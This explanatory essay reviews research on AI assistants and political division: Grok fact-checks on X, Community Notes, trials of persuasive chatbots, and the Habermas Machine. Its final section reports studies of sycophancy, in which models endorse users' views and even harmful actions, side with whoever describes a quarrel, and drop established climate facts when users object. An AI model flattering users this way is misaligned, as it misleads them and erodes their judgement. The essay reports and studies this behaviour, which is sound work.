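Renault and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans to test whether people believe these verdicts. Reading a bot's fact-check made their beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But an earlier experiment, reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), found that an AI's fact-checks could leave people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

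Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity. A general dislike of machines is unlikely to be the cause. In three experiments with 3,978 people, *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found that fact-checks worked just as well when readers knew that AI had been involved. The split is more likely due to Grok's owner, Elon Musk, who has taken sides in American politics.

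Republicans already tend to ask Grok, and Democrats Perplexity. If that continues and each side discounts the other's bot, people could come to agree within their own party while the parties move apart, as in the earlier tax example. How far apart they move depends on how much the bots differ. Grok and Perplexity gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, which is enough to keep many arguments going. But on most posts, a Republican asking Grok and a Democrat asking Perplexity would get the same verdict or a fairly similar one.

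Grok's reputation could help mainstream information reach people who distrust the sources it usually comes from. Mantzarlis notes that Grok still relies on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. A Republican who would dismiss a Reuters fact-check might accept the same facts from Grok, but some do not accept them from Grok either. Among users whose profiles emphasised patriotism and conservatism, Mei and colleagues classed Grok as an adversary in 16.9% of exchanges, compared with 12.2% overall, and some users complained that the mainstream media had captured it. Grok also may not keep relying on these sources, since xAI can change its instructions at any time.

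### Whether it makes arguments calmer

People who correct strangers on X are often insulted, and tagging Grok might help them avoid this. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared replies to false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration and crime, climate change, and supposedly staged mass shootings. The study randomly selected ten replies on each subject that corrected the claim in the user's own words and ten that used Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on their writer, compared with none of the 50 that used Grok.

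Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference, even with only 100 replies. If the 50 Grok corrections are treated as a random sample, the true rate of attacks on such corrections is probably below about 7%, compared with roughly 58% to 83% for human corrections. But the two groups may not be comparable. The study counted a bare question to Grok as a correction, and asking "is this true?" is milder than telling a stranger "this is false". People who prefer to ask Grok may also be less combative to begin with.

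Another problem is that the study included only corrections that had received at least one reply. For a human correction, this usually meant that another person had answered, and people who answer a correction are often annoyed by it. The 72% therefore probably overstates the risk of correcting someone. A question to Grok, on the other hand, normally gets a reply from Grok. If that reply counted, some of the Grok corrections may have had no human response at all. Few people see these exchanges, and 56.9% of Grok's replies in the sample that Mei and colleagues followed drew no reply.

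Some users may also have directed their anger at Grok instead of at the person correcting them. Mei and colleagues found users criticising Grok's behaviour in 7.9% of exchanges, often in the middle of a debate with it. If the person making the correction is insulted less, they may be more willing to correct someone again. That would be useful, but it would not mean that the two sides disliked each other any less. To find out whether Grok itself makes the difference, researchers would have to randomly assign people to post the same correction either in their own words or through Grok.

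In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) tested a related feature, AI summaries of discussions, in two randomised experiments on simulated social media sites. People who saw the summaries wrote better comments, with no consistent rise in toxicity, but engaged less with the threads. Their comments also became closer in meaning to the summary, which is a small, measured case of homogenisation.

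The drop in engagement is harder to judge. Some people may have stayed out because the summary told them what they wanted to know, which is no loss. Others may have had a good objection but not posted it because they thought the matter was settled.

AI that helps people write had nearly the opposite effect. In Møller, Romero and colleagues' *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), participants had tools that suggested comments, gave feedback or started conversations. More people took part and they wrote more, but readers tended to find the AI-assisted content worse than human writing, and the human conversation that followed in those threads also got worse. Grok's replies are more like the summaries, since people read them but still do their own writing. But no experiment of either kind has tested Grok in a live argument between people who already dislike each other.

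### What has happened to Community Notes

The volunteers who corrected the airport video belong to Community Notes, which X launched in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor writes a short note on a post, other contributors rate it, and X shows it under the post only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. To work this out, X fits a model to the ratings, which in simplified form is:

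predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's leaning)

When left-leaning raters like a note and right-leaning raters dislike it, the last term accounts for the split, so the note's helpfulness score stays low no matter how many people on the left approve. The score rises if both sides like the note, because political leaning can't explain those ratings. X publishes notes that score above 0.4.

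Grok's replies go through no such test, but they are much more common than visible Community Notes. Wack and Warren's final sample had 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about, and 3.3% of them had a visible note. Grok gave about 30 answers for each of those notes. The notes typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. Notes also can't be used to publicly confirm that a post is accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in the sample, but X's rules kept all of them from public view. Requiring agreement can also leave posts on the most divisive subjects without notes, according to research cited in Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford's *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

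Participation in Community Notes fell around the time that Grok arrived. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used the three months before Grok's launch to project participation without it, then compared the projection with the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly, according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Renault and colleagues also noticed the drop in notes. They suspected that people were using Grok instead, but said that their paper did not establish the cause.

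The decline in note submissions has several other possible causes. NBC News reported that submissions began to fall in February 2025, the month before Grok's launch. That same month, Musk alleged without evidence that foreign governments were gaming the system. Traffic to X also fell, from about 4.7 billion visits in January to 4.4 billion in May, though submissions fell more steeply. X attributed the decline to "natural swings". In May 2025, a breakdown briefly hid all notes, and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual level. This happened during the three months whose decline Zhou and Hou attributed to Grok.

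Community Notes had been losing volunteers for longer than that. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 40% of people who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023 were still writing a year later, against 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. By then X had opened the programme to users everywhere, so it could no longer make up for departures by expanding to new countries. Writers' notes also became less likely to appear, as the share that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.

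There is only weak evidence that people give up writing notes when nobody sees them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared new writers whose first note scored just above 0.4, the threshold for publication, with those whose first note scored just below it, reasoning that luck mostly decides which of these notes get published. They estimated that publication raised the chance of writing a second note by 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the true effect could be zero.

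Bobek and colleagues tested the link with Grok more directly by comparing individual posts. Posts that drew more questions to Grok were no less likely to attract requests for notes or to end up with a published one. This counts against the idea that a Grok reply satisfies people who would otherwise have requested a note on the same post. But volunteers could still have gradually lost interest in the programme as they saw Grok answering everywhere. Grok probably did draw some effort away from Community Notes, but the size of its effect is unknown.

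The number of notes has since recovered. X began admitting AI-written notes in September 2025. The total number of notes written rose from 2.75 million on 1 June 2026 to 3.13 million on 1 October, or about 96,000 a month, compared with an average of 64,000 a month from January 2024 to May 2026. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, a handful of AI writers now produce most of the notes that X publishes, and human writers produce far fewer than at their peak.

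AI writers can submit notes but cannot rate them, so people still decide what appears. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker ran an AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in the center were all more likely to rate the AI's notes helpful, by 10 percentage points among centrists. This is better evidence that AI can give opponents a common account of the facts than anything known about Grok's replies, because people of different politics judged the same notes. But the raters had volunteered to check posts, and may be more open to correction than most people on X.

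The raters' job may get harder as Grok and Community Notes draw on each other. Grok cites notes as evidence, and DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, found incorrect notes that cited Grok. She also found that X's own AI note-writing tool had drafted an incorrect note. It cited NBC News and Wikipedia to support a viral screenshot that seemed to show a batch of 24,000 votes with none for the candidate Spencer Pratt. The screenshot matched what news sites had briefly displayed, but only because the Associated Press's figures lagged. The tool later corrected the note, and the incorrect version never got enough agreement from raters for X to show it.

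## What happens when people discuss politics with an assistant

A private conversation with an assistant, unlike a reply from Grok on X, can last as long as the user likes and address the user's own reasons for their beliefs. Researchers have run many randomised trials of such conversations since 2024. They typically pay several hundred to several thousand people to chat with an assistant for five to twenty minutes, ask them the same questions before and after, and compare their answers with those of a control group that did something else.

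The instructions researchers gave the assistant heavily affect what these trials can show. In some trials, it answered questions or discussed a topic much as it would in everyday use. In others, researchers told it to talk people out of a belief, move them towards the political centre, or speak as a supporter of the other party. Trials in which the assistant was told to persuade show what someone could achieve by using it that way, but they are weaker evidence about everyday use.

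### Learning facts

In a British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people researched political topics with either an assistant or an internet search, which makes the trial among the closest to ordinary use. In the study's statistical model, research widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in false ones by 0.26. Using an assistant instead of a search engine added 0.02 to that, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13.

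The researchers had decided in advance that any difference under 0.05 was negligible, and they concluded that the two tools worked equally well. But the plausible range extends well past 0.05 in both directions, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate difference. An assistant could be about 50% more effective than a search engine, or about a third less effective. The assistant saved people 6 to 10% of their time.

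In another trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a side chosen at random. Neither instruction left people with less accurate beliefs than the standard version did. Perhaps an assistant can take someone's side on immigration policy and still give them accurate figures.

After researching these topics, people also agreed more with progressive statements and less with conservative ones. The shift was almost the same whether they had used an assistant or a search engine, so a leftward slant found only in assistants can't explain it. The facts people found may have favoured progressive positions on these topics, or websites and models may share a slant, since models are trained largely on text from the web.

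### Giving up a conspiracy theory

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) challenged many psychologists' assumption that evidence alone could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories because people hold them for other reasons. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they thought supported it. A language model summarized this in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked either with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against the theory using evidence that addressed their reasons, or with an assistant about an unrelated topic.

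The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, so someone who started 80% sure would typically end about 64% sure. The effect lasted at least two months and occurred even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues issued corrected data, which lowered the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The corrected data still showed the 20% reduction and its persistence.

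Psychologists often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The effects in the two original experiments were 0.79 and 1.15, far larger than those of most attempts to correct false beliefs.

The effect may have been so large because believers were responding to the evidence, deferring to a machine they considered neutral, or warming to a patient and friendly partner. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant would try to change their minds, and presented the exchange to others as a debate. They also halved the length of the assistant's answers, told it to inform instead of persuade, and in one version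 replaced the conversation with a single message written for that participant. The effect persisted in all of these versions. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the assistant to persuade people without facts or reasoned argument.

The second of these experiments included a control group that chatted about something else, such as cats and dogs. The researchers needed this group because they kept only people who had rated their theory at 50 or higher. Some of these people would have given an unusually high rating that day and a lower one the next time, whatever happened in between. This effect, called regression to the mean, is easy to mistake for persuasion without a control group.

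Believing that they were talking to a neutral machine does not seem to explain why people changed their minds. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports on another experiment, in which the effect was similar whether people thought their partner was a machine or a human. The experiment had nearly 1,000 participants, according to ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Grok's owner therefore remains the more likely reason its fact-checks divide Republicans and Democrats.

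An assistant's patience seems to matter less than Williams and Hanania suggest in persuading people who would resist an expert, since a debate or a single message also worked. The results fit better with Hanania's other point, that an assistant can produce relevant facts about almost any theory, which hardly any human opponent can do. Costello and colleagues think that human opponents might do about as well if they had the same evidence.

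Conversation does make assistants more persuasive in some settings. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) told assistants to argue for a political position and found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a fixed message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more so. The results of the two studies may differ because the single message in *Just the Facts* answered reasons that the participant had already written down, much as a conversation would have.

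When someone stops believing a false theory, their beliefs become more accurate and also closer to those of people who never believed it. Matthews and Williams hope for this outcome, but the assistants in most of these experiments had instructions to produce it.

### Whether opposing groups move closer

Political opponents can learn facts without moving closer together. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested an assistant instructed to bring them closer. In the first of two trials, 811 Americans rated how much the US should support Ukraine, on a seven-point scale from no support to whatever it would take to win. Walter excluded anyone who chose the midpoint, which was to keep support at its current level. GPT-4o was given each person's answer and had six minutes to persuade them towards the midpoint, using fact-checked arguments suited to their side. The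 control group talked to a version of GPT-4o meant to make them more confident in the view they already held.

The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the midpoint than the validating one did. Walter describes this as a fall in polarisation of about 20 percentage points, but the paper's main text does not define that percentage. The distance between the average liberal and the average conservative is a clearer measure. It shrank by 15%, from 1.86 points to 1.58, and did not change in the control group. People who had talked to the persuading chatbot were still closer to the midpoint a month later, in a survey Walter disguised as an unrelated study.

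Burn-Murdoch's simulation assumed that people move a fifth of the way towards a chatbot's position. The assistant in Walter's study argued hard for its position, using prepared arguments, and moved people 15% of the way on average. An ordinary conversation would presumably move them less. Most participants gave the same answer before and after, so the average reflects a minority who moved by a whole point or more, whereas the simulation had everybody shifting a little.

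Walter's second trial, with 838 people, was about immigration. It compared the assistant with human persuaders, who earned a dollar if they succeeded, and with a written list of the same arguments. Walter found no significant difference between the three and estimates the reduction at roughly 10 percentage points for each. If anything, the written list did best. However, this trial had no group that went without persuasion, and Walter had again left out people at the midpoint, so some of the movement towards it was probably regression to the mean.

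In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) gave their assistants no position to argue for. They assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either policy proposals or, as a control, travel with one of six leading models. They compared the resulting changes in opinion with those from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions competing experts and then answers the survey again. All 65 proposals came from earlier polls of this kind.

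On average, the conversations moved opinion in broadly the same direction as the polls had. But the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the polls, and widened by 0.03 points after the conversations. The margin of error on the second figure is a little under 0.2 points either way, so the conversations may have narrowed the gap slightly, but almost certainly by less than the polls did. Individual opinions also became a little more varied, though not significantly more than among people who had talked about travel.

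All six models changed people's views in nearly the same way. Participants liked some models much more than others, rating DeepSeek's highly and GPT-5 poorly, but this made little difference to their opinions. A Grok user and a Claude user would therefore tend to move in the same direction, which supports part of the case that assistants give people a common account. They would not necessarily move closer together, though. If the average Democrat's rating of a proposal goes from 7 to 7.3 and the average Republican's from 4 to 4.3, both may have responded to the same arguments, but they are still 3 points apart.

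The assistants' instructions probably explain most of the difference between Walter's result and this one. Walter's assistant tried to move supporters of Ukraine down the scale and opponents up, so any effect it had would narrow the gap. An assistant with no such target may give both parties the same considerations, or it may mostly develop whatever view the user starts with. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy could explain their result, but they did not test this. Walter's validating chatbot is slight evidence against that explanation, because it was designed to be sycophantic and still did not widen the gap between liberals and conservatives. However, the conversations lasted only six minutes, which is a short time to entrench anyone's views.

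The topics also differed. Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about how AI chatbots should behave, and the parties may have differed little on those to begin with. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant information had changed since the last poll on it. But the difference in topics cannot explain why deliberative polls narrowed the gap between the parties on the same proposals.

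Part of the explanation is that a deliberative poll is a demanding standard. Its participants have much more time than a ten-minute chat allows, and they hear from people who disagree with them. The polls also took place between 2019 and 2023 with different participants, so people weren't randomly assigned to a poll or a chatbot. Walter's comparison was easier to beat because the other chatbot was meant to keep people's views unchanged.

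Assistants that argue back bring people's opinions closer together, as we would expect if instructions are what matters. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,035 Americans about four divisive issues, including gun regulation and Ukraine. In the main conditions, an assistant argued against each person's most extreme answer. Whether the assistant was blunt or considerate, these participants ended up a little under 0.3 standard deviations less extreme than people who had chatted about firefighters.

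The assistant also has to argue against the person's own view. Teachers sometimes make pupils argue against their own opinion, because classroom studies have found that this reduces polarisation. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tried the exercise on 527 Americans with GPT-5.1 as the opponent and found the reverse. People who defended their own view softened it more than those who played devil's advocate, by 0.20 standard deviations. The assistant always argued against the side the participant had to take, so people defending their own view heard good arguments against it, while devil's advocates heard an eloquent case for what they already believed.

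Movement towards the midpoint does not show that people became better informed, and neither does the retreat from extremes in Burn-Murdoch's simulation. Walter's participants reported learning new things, and those in the second trial who said they had learned more also tended to move further. This suggests that information caused some of the movement, but it is only a correlation between how much people said they had learned and how far their answers moved.

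### Feelings about the other side

In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the assistant's manner clearly affected how people felt about their opponents, but not their opinions on the issue. One version flatly contradicted people, while another acknowledged their views, hedged its own and asked questions. People who talked to the considerate version felt warmer towards those who disagreed with them than the firefighter group did, by 0.23 standard deviations, and warmer than those who talked to the blunt version, by 0.55. Blunt argument therefore seems to have made people like their opponents less, even though it moved them closer to their opponents' position.

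An assistant can also play the part of a political opponent. In four of the five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to a chatbot that answered as a typical member of the other party. Many people avoid such conversations with humans. In the remaining study, participants were willing to spend nearly ten minutes thinking about their own death to avoid a three-minute conversation with a real opponent, but only about five minutes to avoid the same conversation with a chatbot.

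Ten minutes with the chatbot corrected some false beliefs about the other party. Democrats had greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale, while the Republican chatbot scored 3.08. The chatbot also understated Republicans' concern, but it was more accurate than the Democrats' initial guesses, so those guesses improved, as in the school-budget example.

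Both parties rated each other 4.3 points warmer afterwards on the 100-point feeling thermometer. In a separate study on immigration, 67% of participants who had talked to the chatbot then chose to have a real conversation with an opponent rather than contemplate death for three minutes, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's supposed party and its opinion separately. Each of the 1,983 participants talked to a chatbot presented as a member of their own party or the other one, which either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Compared with talking to a member of their own party who agreed, talking to a member of the other party who agreed reduced affective polarisation by 5.3 points, or 11%, mostly because people warmed to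 the other party. Talking to a member of their own party who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because people cooled towards their own party.

The second result shows a weakness in the usual measure, which also falls when people come to like their own side less, a change few would call reconciliation. Participants' opinions on the issue did not change measurably in any of the conversations. Hostility can therefore fall while disagreement stays the same. Opinions can also move closer without any increase in warmth.

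### How long the effects last

The table lists the main trials. Unless it gives another scale, effects are in standard deviations.

| Trial | What the assistant did | Compared with | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues, 1,147 people | Answered questions | Internet search | Similar gains in knowledge | Not measured |
| Costello and colleagues (2024), 2,044 people after correction | Argued against a conspiracy theory | Unrelated chat | Belief down about 20% | Still present after two months |
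| Costello and colleagues (2026), 2,193 people | The same, with one feature changed at a time | Standard version; unrelated chat | Much weaker only without facts | Not measured |
| Walter, first trial, 811 people | Argued for the midpoint on Ukraine | Chatbot that validated people's views | Gap between liberals and conservatives down 15% | Effect on distance from midpoint still present after a month |
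| Walter, second trial, 838 people | Argued for the midpoint on immigration | Human persuaders; written arguments | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Hewitt and colleagues, 4,088 people | Discussed policy proposals | Earlier deliberative polls; chat about travel | Party gap up 0.03 points, against a fall of 0.31 in the polls | Not measured |
| Hruschka and Appel, 1,035 people | Argued against people's most extreme view | Unrelated chat | Opinions less extreme by just under 0.3; warmth up 0.23 with a considerate manner | Not measured |
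| Zhu and colleagues, 527 people | Argued against people defending their own view | Arguing with people playing devil's advocate | Hostility down by 0.21 more | Gone after two weeks |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, final study, 1,104 people | Spoke as a member of the other party | Unrelated chat | Warmth up 0.46 | 0.05 after a week, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues, 1,983 people | Spoke as an opponent who agreed | Chatbot from own party that agreed | Affective polarisation down 5.3 points | Gone after a month |

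Changes in feeling faded in all three trials with a follow-up. The follow-up by Zhu and colleagues is the least certain, because they measured hostility in connection with a different issue the second time. When Lira Luttges and colleagues pooled two of their studies, they found a small lasting effect of 0.12, concentrated among the most extreme partisans.

Changes in factual belief seem to last longer, though most of the evidence for this comes from the conspiracy experiments. One possible reason is that a believer who has learned of a flaw in their evidence will remember it whenever they think about the theory again. Warmth towards the other party may fade sooner because the daily political news gives people new reasons to dislike that party.

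The evidence on how long changes in political opinion last is mixed. Walter's effect lasted a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared assistants with skilled human persuaders. The assistants' effect on attitudes was still detectable in a later survey, but only about 14% of it remained. In the same research, neither the assistant nor professional fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate to charity about four and a half months later.

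Fading matters less if people have such conversations every week, since each one could renew the effect. But the effect could also weaken with repetition, as people get used to the assistant's arguments. A single session can't show which would happen.

### The Habermas Machine

An assistant can also mediate between people who disagree. Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes an early example, in which a chatbot suggested more constructive wording for messages between two people on opposite sides of the gun control debate. Argyle, Bail and colleagues reported in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023) that these suggestions improved the conversations without measurably changing participants' policy views.

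The best-known mediator of this kind tries to find a position that a whole group can accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind named it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in Britain for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works as follows:

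1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group.
3. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks a winner by holding a simulated vote.
4. The members read the winning statement and criticise it.
5. The system uses their criticisms to draft and rank new statements, and the members judge the result.

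Participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The participants' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. A later virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents gave similar results.

The main criticism of such tools is that they produce an illusion of consensus. The system searches for wording that everyone will approve, and vague wording is often the easiest to approve. In the town arguing about its high street, everybody might endorse a statement that the council should reduce traffic while protecting local shops, but the shopkeeper and her neighbours would still disagree about whether to close the road.

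People's own positions shifted, which partly answers this criticism, since a vague statement alone would not change anyone's mind. But some people may have found the other side's reasons convincing, while others may have gone along with a text that looked like their group's settled view. Support for the majority's position grew, which is consistent with both explanations, although the revised statements did take account of the minority's criticisms. Researchers could learn more by asking members privately, some weeks later, which specific policies they would accept.

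The Habermas Machine also does not check facts. If everyone in a group believes the same false thing about crime, the statement they approve may well repeat it, leaving them more united but no better informed. Approving a statement also doesn't commit anyone to anything. People who have each approved a paragraph on a screen lack the long relationships that held ISAIAH together, and may see little reason to compromise when it has to be turned into policy.

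### Months of ordinary use

In nearly all of these trials, the researchers chose the topic or the assistant's task, and the participants were paid volunteers. In everyday use, people decide whether to bring up politics. Their assistant's memory may include earlier conversations and which party they support, and they may discuss its answers with friends who have asked a different assistant. No trial has yet measured how months of such use affect people's knowledge, opinions and feelings towards opponents.

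The little evidence about everyday use comes from surveys. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports on a Collective Intelligence Project survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries. Respondents said social media was nearly three times as likely as conversations with AI to make them doubt their beliefs, and 77% wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. This fits the worry that ordinary assistants seldom argue back. But people also ask assistants for recipes and spreadsheet help, which give them little reason to doubt their beliefs, whereas social media shows them opinions they never asked for.

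*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* is a published design for an experiment that could provide more conclusive evidence but has not yet been run. It would follow 600 to 900 adults for six months. One group would get free access to an assistant and use it as they liked, another would use the same assistant instructed to present several perspectives, and a control group would get no access to it.

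The experiment could also miss a real effect. More than a billion people already use assistants, so many members of the control group would use one anyway, which would make any effect look smaller. With 200 to 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or a somewhat smaller one if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier answers. The lasting change in warmth that Lira Luttges and colleagues found was about half that size. A change too small to detect this way could still decide a close election if it moved many voters in the same direction.

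## Assistants that agree with whoever is asking

Assistants tend to agree with the views people reveal in their questions, so people who ask the same model about the same thing may get different answers. This weakens the argument that assistants will give people a common set of facts, which assumes that everyone gets roughly the same answer. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or more certain than they should be. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsing a claim, a preference or someone's view of themselves when the situation calls for correction or qualification.

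### Why one model gives different answers

Assistants may agree with users partly because companies train them on people's approval. In a common form of post-training, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the company adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to pick answers that agree with the user, the assistant learns to agree.

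In research at Meta, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for a preference for agreeable answers in three large collections of comparisons. In one from Anthropic, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on answers, and 1.5 points in a collection designed to include people from several countries. Often the agreeable answer was also right, because the user's claim was true. People's taste for flattery therefore seems too weak to explain sycophancy by itself. But a model rewarded for agreeing with people who are right may also learn to agree with people who are wrong. On Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement also rose to 23.4 points when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships.

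Companies also use AI models to grade answers during training. The researchers trained a small model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they chose because they seemed likely to reward agreement. Its rate of inappropriate agreement was about three points higher than when they trained it with instructions that played those values down.

Information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points on average across 14 models. An earlier conversation that revealed a person's personality and opinions also raised it, even when that person was not the user, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. Memory of past chats may therefore increase sycophancy both by revealing the user's beliefs and by making the exchange more personal.

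Users can also reveal their views in how they phrase a question. Someone who asks why rent control fails and someone who asks how it helps tenants will get different arguments from any helpful assistant, and both answers may be true. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises research showing that stating an opinion is enough to make models more sycophantic, while claiming to be an expert adds almost nothing. Objecting to an answer can have the same effect. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that researchers from UNESCO and University College London could quickly get popular models to abandon established facts about the climate. If two people receive the same correct answer and only one objects, they can end up with different answers.

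### One quarrel, two accounts

Marta and Jo book a holiday cottage together and pay £300 each. Six days before the trip, Jo's father goes into hospital and she cancels. Marta goes anyway with a cousin, and Jo asks for her money back. At this point Jo thinks she should get £200, and Marta thinks £100 would be fair.

Marta tells an assistant that a friend dropped out at the last minute and is demanding a refund. The assistant replies that cancelling late has a cost and that Marta is entitled to keep the money. The friend, Jo, tells the same assistant that her father was in hospital, that somebody else used her place and that Marta won't pay her back. It replies that her request is entirely reasonable. Marta now offers nothing and Jo wants the full £300, so the gap between them has grown from £100 to £300.

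Neither woman lied, but Marta left out the hospital and the cousin, and Jo left out how late she had cancelled. Some of the difference between the replies therefore comes from incomplete facts, which anyone hearing one side of a quarrel has to work with, rather than from sycophancy. But a sensible friend would have asked Marta why Jo cancelled and asked Jo when she did it.

Researchers can separate sycophancy from missing facts by describing the same conflict to a model from each side in turn. In one such test, summarised in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts.

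### Advice that makes people surer they are right

The best-known study of such advice appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models three kinds of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice.
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where readers had decided that they were.
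- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The researchers measured how often the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They counted only replies that took a clear position:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + replies that declined to endorse)

On average, the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

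The 49% figure averages the results for general advice and for the Reddit posts, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Humans endorsed 39% of the actions in the general advice set and none in the Reddit set, and the models' rates were higher by 48 and 51. These differences, and so the 49% average, must be in percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. On general advice, then, the models endorsed the user's actions about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans.

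That figure covers only replies that took a clear enough position, and for the typical model just 885 of the 3,027 replies to general questions did so. The Reddit result has a different weakness. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the models had to choose between two verdicts, at fault or not at fault. Readers had found all of these posters at fault, so a model that chose at random would have sided with half of them. The 51% could therefore reflect poor judgement as much as flattery. Describing each conflict from both sides is a better test, because a model with poor judgement but no bias towards the user would tend to favour the same person each time.

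Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with Reddit that they were wrong. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table compares people who got agreement with people who got disapproval.

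| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

For people discussing their own conflicts, these differences were about one point and half a point respectively on seven-point scales. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote to the other person. Of those who had received a disapproving reply from the assistant, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

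Neither friendliness nor the belief that a human wrote the reply significantly changed these effects. Participants rated the agreeable and disapproving assistants as equally objective, perhaps because the flattery often came in neutral, academic language. When asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Agreeable replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

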